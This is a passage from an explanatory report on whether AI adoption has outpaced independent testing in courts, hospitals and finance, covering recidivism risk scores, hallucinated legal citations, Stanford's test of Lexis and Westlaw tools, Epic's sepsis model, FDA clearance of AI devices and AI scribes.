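The comparison somewhat favoured the humans, because they learned after each answer whether they had been right, which judges rarely do. Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and got similar results under the same conditions, but algorithms did better than people who had no feedback or had to consider more information. Risk scores are therefore probably a little more accurate than unaided judgement, but they are still wrong about a third of the defendants, and a long questionnaire adds little accuracy beyond two basic facts.

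Courts often adopted these instruments without local validation. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing although no one had finished validating them on the state's population, and it required a written warning that said so. Kentucky began using the PSA in 2013. DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues tested its predictions on local defendants in *Public safety assessment* (2020), with money from the foundation that had supported its development. By then such tools were common. Mapping Pretrial Injustice, a campaigning website, cites a 2019 survey in which 73% of 91 jurisdictions used one to decide on release or detention.

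### What Kentucky's judges did with the scores

In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider risk scores in bail decisions. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied the effects in more than a million criminal cases, and the American Judges Association's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2017) reproduces her abstract. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of defendants whom judges released without bail money rose by 13 percentage points in the first months. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared because judges were returning to their old habits. The number of people who actually left jail rose only slightly, and missed hearings and new offences also rose.

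Judges had stopped following the formula, though it hadn't become less accurate over those years. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* also describes a 2019 study which found that judges were more likely to override a recommendation to release moderate-risk defendants if the defendants were Black. Judges apparently found the same risk label more worrying when the defendant was Black than when the defendant was white.

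A judge who overrides a score may be right, since he or she may know something that its nine facts leave out. But because of such overrides, a validation study that compares scores with later arrests cannot show what effect adopting the instrument will have in court. Kentucky in effect tested the instrument and judges' use of it together, on all its defendants. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), who studied Virginia as well as Kentucky, concluded that the effects depend crucially on how judges use the tools. In *Judging Risk*, Brandon Garrett and John Monahan similarly complain that critics had argued at length about whether the instruments were valid and fair but had largely neglected how decision-makers use them.

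### Counting invented cases

Lawyers' trouble with generative AI became widely known in 2023, when a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most legal professionals now use general-purpose AI tools at work. In a summer 2026 survey, 96% of law students working at firms said they used AI there, up from 80% a year earlier.

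Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has kept a public database of court decisions about such hallucinations since April 2025. It held 206 cases in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

This elevenfold rise is in recorded cases, so it doesn't show how unreliable the technology is. *AI Hallucination Cases* covers only cases in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few unconfirmed ones, according to Charlotin's notes to the database. For an error to be counted, someone had to file it, someone had to notice it, and the judge had to write about it. Nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write, or how many of the bad ones went unnoticed. The count would double if four times as many lawyers used AI and each was half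 as likely to file an invented case. It would also rise if judges got better at checking.

The recent fall in the count needs the same caution. Charlotin logged 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the first part of the fourth, and he attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools. He may well be right, since use was growing at the same time. However, the figures for the latest months will probably rise as he finds more decisions. Courts also rule weeks or months after a filing, so any improvement in the tools shows up late in the count.

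The database also combines cases involving lawyers with cases involving people who represent themselves. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October 2026, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Most court orders do not identify the AI tool. Among the 117 lawyer entries that do, about half mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, but between 30 and 40 mention a product made for lawyers.

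Someone who can't afford a lawyer may still be better off with a chatbot that is usually right. That doesn't justify relying on one for a law firm that could have looked up the case, or for a public official. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales that year with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. In one, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot interviews with a victim's mother and asked for a statement that would make a judge weep and achieve the highest sentence.

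Charlotin himself told Robert that hallucinations are not a major problem, given how many cases courts handle. He is probably right about invented cases, which anyone can catch by looking up the citation. Real cases that do not say what the filing claims are a harder problem. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, notes that 933 of 2,203 matters in the database, or 42%, involved one of these. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of American public defenders, one defender described asking research tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis about insanity defences in Missouri. The answer sounded reasonable and cited a case, but the case didn't support it.

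### The Stanford test of legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate American legal research. In late 2023 and early 2024, both launched AI tools that they marketed as a solution to hallucinations. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a database of real legal documents and gives the results to a language model, which writes the answer.

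Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, ran the first preregistered test of these products, publishing their questions and method before they began. The team, mostly at Stanford University, wrote or collected 202 questions. Eighty covered general legal research, including bar exam questions, and 70 covered differences between jurisdictions or recent changes in the law. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise that a good answer should correct. Legal experts graded every answer by hand. Another grader marked a sample of 48 without seeing the first grades and agreed with them 85% of the time.

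The team counted a response as a hallucination if it was false or "misgrounded", meaning that it cited a source that did not support it. In one of their examples, the response is right that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. They counted a response as incomplete if it was a refusal or gave no sources. The last column of the table shows the share of hallucinations among all responses except the incomplete ones.

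| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 without a legal database, so retrieval helped. But Ask Practical Law AI had a low overall hallucination rate mainly because it often failed to answer. When it gave a full answer, it was wrong nearly half the time.

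Some of the errors were basic. Westlaw's tool generated an answer in which a Nebraska court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which is impossible. It also described several rulings as the opposite of what the court had decided. Lexis+ AI presented a rule as good law and cited the case that had overturned it. Because the case was real and the link worked, the citation was "hallucination-free" by the company's definition. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would also meet that definition.

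The first version of the study tested Lexis+ AI against Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only a library of practical guides, instead of Westlaw's main research tool. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reported the companies' fair complaint that this compared "apples to oranges". But Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, had turned down three requests for access. It granted access after the first results came out, and its main tool then hallucinated about twice as often as the other two.

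There are better reasons not to read 17% and 33% as the share of lawyers' everyday questions that the tools answer wrongly. The researchers chose many questions to probe known weaknesses, and a single false statement was enough to fail an answer. That rule counted against Westlaw, whose answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. The products have also changed. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the study predates LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and the version of Westlaw's CoCounsel released that August.

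Adoption did come before the testing. At least 41 of the 100 largest American law firms had begun to use some form of AI by January 2024, two months before the Stanford team asked its first question.

### Whether the tools have improved since

The largest later comparison is more favourable to AI. In July 2025 the testing company Vals AI put 200 research questions from large law firms to three specialised products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), to ChatGPT, and to practising lawyers who could use anything except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what wrote them. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) reports overall scores of 74% to 78% for the AI products and 69% for the lawyers. ChatGPT was as accurate as the specialised tools, at 80%, though its sources were weaker.

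This is the best argument that lawyers were right not to wait. If a lawyer working alone also makes mistakes, a tool that makes fewer is an improvement even at 80% accuracy. The lawyers may have been somewhat better than their scores suggest, because their short answers lost marks for omitting points in the reference answers. The lawyers did better than the AI products on four of the ten question types. Most participants also had trouble with questions involving more than one jurisdiction, where scores averaged 14 points lower.

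Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters appears in the results. Vals lets companies withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. LexisNexis had already withdrawn from an earlier Vals study, telling Artificial Lawyer that a product upgrade had made the findings out of date (*Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*, 2025). That may be true, but a company that upgrades often enough could use this reason to avoid every test. If vendors withdraw when they do badly, the published scores make the market look better than it is.

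Research systems from 2026 still make the errors that Magesh and colleagues described. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) combined four language models with two search methods and asked about European privacy law and a civil code in French. The best combination, which used GPT-5, made at least one unsupported claim in 20% of its answers on privacy law and 8% of those on the civil code. With the other search method, GPT-5's rate on privacy law rose to 36%. But the second method did better when the team counted only claims that the evidence contradicted, which appeared in 5% of answers, compared with 11% for the first. A buyer's choice between the two systems could therefore depend on how errors are defined.

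Demir tested whether language models cite a ruling even when they have no good authority to cite. Each question showed a passage from a court opinion and asked which of several rulings the passage cited. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir had removed the right ruling, so the correct answer was "none of these". The six models chose a ruling anyway in 38% to 86% of these cases. Most were small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, and the best models would probably do better. Demir halved the number of wrong citations by accepting a model's answer only when a second, cautious model agreed.

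Longer tasks are harder still. In May 2026 Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, tested leading models on more than 1,200 pieces of legal work, and they fully completed fewer than 10% (Baruo, 2026, *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB*). Each task had about 60 criteria, and a model had to meet every one. A model that met each criterion 95% of the time, independently, would complete only about 5% of the tasks. A lawyer must still review the models' work, though the low completion rate doesn't mean that most of it is bad.

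These tests suggest that current tools invent fewer cases but still misread real ones. The drop in invented cases is uncertain, because Demir cites research in which GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, produced false citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Charlotin may still be right to credit better tools if products now search for and check citations that the underlying model would get wrong. There seems to be no public test of the current Lexis and Westlaw products comparable to Stanford's, but there are court records. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) describes *United States v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, apparently after the August 2025 release.

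### Judges and their staff

Judges have been slower than lawyers to adopt generative AI, but many now use it. In late 2025 researchers from Northwestern University emailed a random sample of 502 American federal judges, and 112 replied. LawSites' *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that more than 60% of those who replied had used it in their judicial work, but fewer than a quarter used it weekly or daily. The 60% figure has a margin of error of about nine points even if the judges who replied were typical, and judges who like AI may have been more willing to answer.

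Some uses of AI in court are close to the decision itself. Judges use it to draft jury instructions and prepare questions for hearings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). One magistrate judge in Florida used it during a hearing to research a question that had just come up. An opponent and a judge can catch an error in a lawyer's brief before it affects the ruling, but an error in the ruling binds the parties unless somebody challenges it.

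In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew faulty rulings that their staff had used AI to prepare. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had issued an opinion with false quotations, and Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had issued an order that named people who had nothing to do with the case. In letters to Senator Chuck Grassley that October, the judges explained that an intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI search engine. Both drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

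AI was used this way in Neals's chambers despite a policy against it, so a ban is weak evidence that nobody in a judge's chambers uses AI. In the Northwestern survey, 20% of judges formally prohibit AI in their chambers, nearly 18% discourage it, and a third permit or encourage it, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*. The study itself, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), reports that about a quarter have no official policy.

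### What court rules require

Most court rules on AI tell users to check its output but seldom require anyone to test the tool. The US federal courts' interim guidance of July 2025 permits AI, but warns judges not to delegate decisions to it and asks them to verify its output. A more ambitious attempt to write federal rules has stalled over how to define AI and how much work to impose on lawyers. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are close to shelving it. States have gone further. California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* describes a new Florida rule that requires anyone who files a document to verify that its authorities exist and its citations are accurate.

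In England and Wales, judges have had access to Microsoft's Copilot Chat since at least 2025. In December of that year, a member of the House of Lords asked the government what assessment it had made of AI tools in the courts. The minister replied that the judiciary has its own procedures and pointed to its published guidance (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Courts*, 2025). The opening of the reply gives no test results. In October 2026, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* committed judges to "strict safeguards and robust testing".

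Brazil's courts have built or planned well over a hundred AI projects to cope with a huge backlog, and their rules are more detailed. In March 2025 the National Council of Justice adopted Resolution 615, which sorts court AI by risk and requires an impact assessment and continuous monitoring for high-risk systems. The resolution also forbids courts to use AI to predict from someone's traits or behaviour whether they will reoffend. American courts have used software for that purpose for decades.

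Neither the American federal courts nor those of England and Wales appear to have published a test of a generative AI tool on judicial work before judges started using one. Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, argues that the judiciary should run its own secure sandbox where judges can try the leading models. Narrower tools can be tested. Brazil's Supreme Court worked with the University of Brasília on Victor, which sorts incoming appeals by document type and legal theme. In *VICTOR* (2020), Pedro Luz de Araujo and colleagues published results for several classifiers on a dataset of more than 45,000 appeals. This was possible because the court's staff had already labelled the documents, whereas a drafting assistant has no existing set of correct answers to be checked against.

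## Has the use of AI in hospitals outrun its testing?

American hospitals have often started using AI before it had been independently tested, although researchers have since published far more test results for hospital AI than for military AI. The gap between use and testing varies by type of system. Hundreds of hospitals had used a sepsis prediction model for up to three years before an outside team published a test showing that it performed poorly. Medical devices that contain AI need a regulator's authorisation, but their makers seldom have to show that patients do better. Software that writes doctors' notes had reached most hospitals by 2025, when the first large randomised trials of it appeared.

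### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and it contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early antibiotics save lives, but the first signs are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from data already in the record. It is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk score from 0 to 100. The score updates every 15 to 20 minutes, and staff get an alert when it passes a threshold the hospital chooses.

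In June 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues published the first independent test of Epic's sepsis model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, using the records to identify which patients had developed sepsis and checking the scores the model had given before it began. In a randomly chosen pair of one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time. This measure is called the area under the curve (AUC). A coin toss would get 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%.

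Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. With the alert threshold set at 6, the model missed 1,709 of these cases. Its sensitivity, the share of real cases it caught, was therefore 33%. It also raised an alert for 6,128 patients who never had sepsis, which makes its specificity, the share of healthy cases it correctly left alone, 83%. ("Healthy" here only means free of sepsis.)

As in the example of Maven and the tanks, most alerts can be false when real cases are rare. Of 1,000 patients, 70 will develop sepsis and the model will flag 33% of them, or about 23. It will also flag 17% of the other 930, or about 158. The chance that an alert is right is therefore

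0.33 × 0.07 / (0.33 × 0.07 + 0.17 × 0.93) = 0.127,

or about one in eight. Higher sensitivity alone would not have fixed this. A model that caught all 70 cases with the same specificity would still be wrong in about two alerts out of three.

Doctors had also spotted many of the same patients themselves. Of the 843 sepsis patients the model flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics promptly. The model issued 38 alerts for every patient whose treatment it might have sped up.

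Epic objected that the researchers had not calibrated the model for their own patients and had defined sepsis differently, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. The first objection is weak because the hospital's threshold was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, and moving a threshold or rescaling the scores can't change the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. Retraining the model on local data could have changed the AUC, but Epic did not yet recommend this.

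The objection about definitions is stronger. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong on its own terms (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Its model was therefore trained to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

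### How the answer leaked into the model

The original model used antibiotic orders as an input. When a doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood test and antibiotics, the orders enter the record and the risk score goes up. If the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis an hour later, an evaluation of the model will count the high score as a successful early warning, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has entered the data the model uses to predict it.

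Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered. They scored the model three times on 77,582 stays at the same hospitals, each time on an earlier part of the stay. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays.

| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
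| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5% of alerts were right and 4.9% of all patients had sepsis, so an alert at that stage was no better than picking a patient at random. The model looked good only when the test included scores from after doctors had acted. In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

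Leakage may not explain the whole drop, since the model also has fewer test results to work with early in a stay. An order for fluids or antibiotics is also only a rough sign of what a doctor was thinking. But the drop is a problem whatever its cause, because the tool is sold as an early warning.

### The replacement

Epic began work on a new sepsis model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan results came out, and released it in 2022 (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022). The new model relies less on antibiotic orders, and Epic now recommends training it on each hospital's own data before use, according to documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. The model also uses the current international definition of sepsis.

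Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's updated sepsis model on 227,091 visits to four health systems, while the old model ran in the background on the same patients. The new model's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the health system, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new model's AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) also found that the new model lost little accuracy when scored before antibiotic orders. Epic seems to have mostly fixed the old model's reliance on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

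False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. These figures somewhat overstate the model's performance because they count each patient once, while a nurse may see many alerts for the same person. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 when each patient counts once and 0.62 when every score counts separately. The share of correct alerts was 14.5% by the first method and 4% by the second.

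The four-system study also shows why hospitals can't rely on each other's results. The threshold score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital like Michigan that used Emory's threshold would miss many more patients. The model also can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, and the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of the total.

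Alerts can also make a model seem more accurate than it is. The study counted a patient as having a suspected infection if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, which an alert may prompt them to do. The researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new model arrived, which suggests that this effect was small.

By August 2025, according to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the new model. The first multicentre test by outsiders was published in February 2026. Adoption had again outpaced independent testing, though the results were much better this time. More than 100 organisations were still using the original model, four years after the first bad results.

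None of these tests measured whether patients lived longer, and the best evidence on that favours the original model. MetroHealth, a Cleveland health system, ran a randomised trial in its emergency department, sending the model's alerts to pharmacists as well as doctors. Patients whose carers saw the alerts got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. An alert can help even when the doctor already suspects sepsis, if it prompts a pharmacist to prepare the drugs faster. This was one hospital's trial of its own system, so it is weak evidence that the model helps patients at hundreds of other hospitals. But the accuracy studies alone can't show that the original model did no good.

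### How many hospitals check their models

Using the American Hospital Association's 2023 annual survey of hospitals' software, Paige Nong and colleagues found that 65% of 2,425 hospitals used predictive models (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*). Of the hospitals using them, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias, such as a higher rate of false alarms for one racial group.

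The remaining 39% probably included hospitals that had checked some of their models, though news coverage often treated them all as having checked none. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) used the same survey and separated hospitals that had checked all or most of their models from those that had checked only some or a few. In 2023, 63% had checked all or most for accuracy and another 17% had checked some or a few. Nong's figures therefore seem to count only hospitals that had checked all or most of their models.

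Hospitals checked their predictive AI more thoroughly in 2024 than the year before. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. Of those, 71% had checked all or most of their models for accuracy, and 57% had checked them for bias. But 15% didn't know whether anyone had checked for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether anyone had checked for bias.

The survey can't show how good the checks were. One person answered for each hospital, usually its head of IT, and only about half of hospitals replied. Respondents could also count tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so someone at a small hospital could answer yes because its parent company had tested the model at a large one. Such a test may not be enough, because the original sepsis model's accuracy varied across nine hospitals and was worse in those with more cancer patients and more sepsis (University of Michigan's *Epic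 sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*).

Hospitals that test AI less also tend to use it less. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 86% of hospitals that belonged to a larger group. Among hospitals that used it, 41% of the independent ones had checked most of their models for accuracy, compared with 76% of those in a group. Independent hospitals probably lag on both measures because they lack money and staff. Their lower adoption means that fewer patients are exposed to untested models, but also that some miss the benefit of good ones.

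### The August 2026 report on testing

The health website Yesil Science reported in August 2026 that more than 90% of health systems had deployed AI from outside suppliers, while fewer than half had the infrastructure to test it properly (*Hospitals Adopt AI Without Testing It First*).

The figures come from *Validation and Trust* (2026), a survey by the Pittsburgh health system UPMC and the research firm KLAS. Yesil Science left out the survey's finding that 92% of organisations evaluate outside AI tools before deployment, but fewer than half have a dedicated platform or environment for testing.

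The sample was also tiny. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* reports that 11 of the 25 executives said they had such an environment. (HIT Consultant (2026) gives the number of health systems as 27.) Even if the 25 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly two thirds. UPMC also has an interest in the finding, since it promotes its own testing platform, Ahavi, alongside the report.

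The survey's more useful finding is that executives meant different things by testing. Some ran formal test cases and required managers to sign off the results, or compared the AI's work with a person's. Others ran only a limited pilot. Several said they had trouble testing AI inside a supplier's platform, or could not easily run it on their own data. So the headline is wrong, but executives who say they tested AI may mean anything from a proper local validation to a few weeks of trying it out.

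### What FDA clearance requires

In the United States, software that reads scans usually counts as a medical device, so companies can't sell it until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises it. Many predictive models in health records avoid this review through an exemption for decision-support software.

Nearly all AI devices go through the FDA's 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness. For software that reads scans, the manufacturer typically tests it on stored images labelled by experts and reports its sensitivity and specificity. It may also ask radiologists to read the same images with and without the software. The FDA doesn't normally require a trial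 of whether patients do better, and it doesn't require each hospital to test the product on its own patients. High-risk devices need full premarket approval, which requires much stronger evidence, but very few AI products fall into that class.

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,200 entries in mid-2025 and has kept growing. About three quarters are for radiology. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), Eric Wu and colleagues examined the public summaries for 130 devices and found that 126 had been tested only retrospectively, on data that hospitals had collected before the study. In *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (2024), Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues found no published clinical validation for 226 of 521 authorised devices, or 43%, and randomised trials for only 22. Companies may have given the FDA data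 that they never published, so at most 43% lacked clinical validation, but hospitals can't use unpublished data to judge a device.

Some of the missing tests might have caught faults early. Branden Lee and colleagues, in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records. Sixty devices, or 6%, had 182 recalls between them, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had no clinical validation.

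This doesn't prove that skipping validation causes recalls. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, perhaps because their products have more users to notice faults, or because investors push them to launch early. A recall may mean only a software update. Still, a trial in a few hospitals would have had a fair chance of finding faults that appeared within months of launch.

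Hospital AI can be tested in randomised trials. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which AI decided which scans needed a second reader. Screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. In the final results, published in 2026, the AI group also had slightly fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, which suggests that the extra detections were not all harmless tumours. The trial recruited from 2021 to 2022, so a hospital that insisted on seeing the full results had to wait about four years.

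Hospitals have generally not waited for evidence of this quality. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 55% of hospitals used AI to help interpret medical images in 2025. In an earlier survey of 43 large health systems, 90% had deployed imaging AI at least partly, according to *The AI use case all health systems are adopting* (Becker's Hospital Review).

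### Scribes

An ambient scribe records a conversation between doctor and patient, transcribes it and uses a language model to draft the medical note, which the doctor corrects and signs. Richwine and colleagues found that 73% of American hospitals used ambient scribes in 2025, making them the most widely used kind of AI in the survey.

In 2025, 77% of hospitals used some form of generative AI, and 61% used generative AI tools built into their electronic health records. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that 31.5% used such built-in tools in 2024, so their use roughly doubled in a year. Generative AI spread faster than electronic health records did in the early 2010s, when the government was paying hospitals to adopt them.

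The hospitals that tested their predictive models most thoroughly adopted generative AI more slowly than some that tested less. Everson and colleagues found that among hospitals that routinely checked their models for accuracy and bias and monitored them after deployment, 40% already used generative AI in 2024 and another 40% planned to within a year. Among hospitals that did only one of these checks, 61% already used it, compared with 28% of those that did none. For-profit hospitals, rather than caution among hospitals that test thoroughly, may account for much of the gap between the first two groups. They reported more checking than other hospitals, and only 6.5% of them had adopted generative AI, while 51% planned to. A few large chains could have produced those figures by deciding to start in 2025.

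Two randomised trials published in late 2025 tested whether AI scribes save time. In one, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, randomly assigned 238 doctors to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival called Nabla, or no scribe for two months. Doctors with Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than the control group, which would save a doctor who writes 20 five-minute notes a day just under ten minutes. Doctors with DAX spent 1.7% less, a difference that could easily have been chance. The doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the saving per visit with a scribe may have been larger.

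Majid Afshar and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin gave 66 clinicians an AI scribe from Abridge, with groups starting at different, randomly chosen times. Clinicians reported less burnout and saved roughly half an hour of documentation a day. But they knew whether they had the scribe, and people who like a new tool may report feeling better for that reason alone.

The trials provide much less evidence about errors. The doctors in Los Angeles reported that the notes "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies, and the researchers recorded one mild harm to a patient. But these were errors that doctors had noticed, and finding the rest would require comparing the signed notes with recordings of the visits. Neither trial was designed to show whether a wrong dose or an invented symptom stayed in the record and affected later treatment, and two months is too short to find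 out.

In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, and found that about 1% of its transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. The Associated Press reported that year that Nabla had built its medical scribe on Whisper and deleted the original audio for data security reasons. Newer speech models are probably better, and doctors' own notes contain mistakes too, but without the recordings nobody can measure whether the software or the doctors are less accurate.

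Health systems nevertheless seem happy with scribes. In the survey of 43 systems, 53% reported a high level of success with AI for documentation. The trials broadly support using scribes to make doctors less tired, but hospitals adopted them before anyone had good evidence about the accuracy of the resulting medical records.

### Chatbots and drafted replies

Richwine and colleagues found that 42% of hospitals used AI to write messages to patients in 2025, and 32% had a chatbot that patients could use directly. The survey didn't cover what the chatbots did, so the 32% may include many hospitals whose chatbots only book appointments.

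An early test of AI-drafted replies to patients shows how important the doctor's review is. In *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, Shan Chen and colleagues (2024) had cancer doctors assess GPT-4's replies to 100 invented patient questions. The doctors judged that about 7% of the drafts could cause severe harm if sent unedited, usually because they understated how urgently the patient needed care. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the rate is surely lower for current models.

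When patients use a chatbot directly, no doctor is there to correct it, and its answers depend on what patients think to mention. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the language models, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group who used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Participants often left out important details or didn't pick the right suggestion from the several that the chatbot offered. A hospital that relied on the models' results alone would have expected patients to do nearly three times as well as they did.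 The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

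## Has the use of AI in finance outrun its testing?

Finance is a partial exception to the pattern. Banks have tested fraud and credit models for decades, usually before relying on them, and they find out fairly soon how many frauds and bad loans a model missed. They have much weaker tests for generative AI, which made up more than half of the AI systems that British financial firms reported in 2026. But very few of those firms let these systems move money or make decisions about customers on their own, so less depends on them than their rapid spread suggests.

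### How much financial firms use AI

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's main financial regulators, survey firms about AI every two years or so. Their 2024 report, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, found that 75% of 118 firms used AI. Much of this was older technology. The most common type of model, at 32% of uses, was gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, accounted for 17%.

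AI made at least some decisions automatically in 55% of the uses, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Among firms that used AI or planned to, 46% said they only partly understood it, and 34% said they understood it completely. The regulators attributed the partial understanding largely to models bought from outside suppliers.

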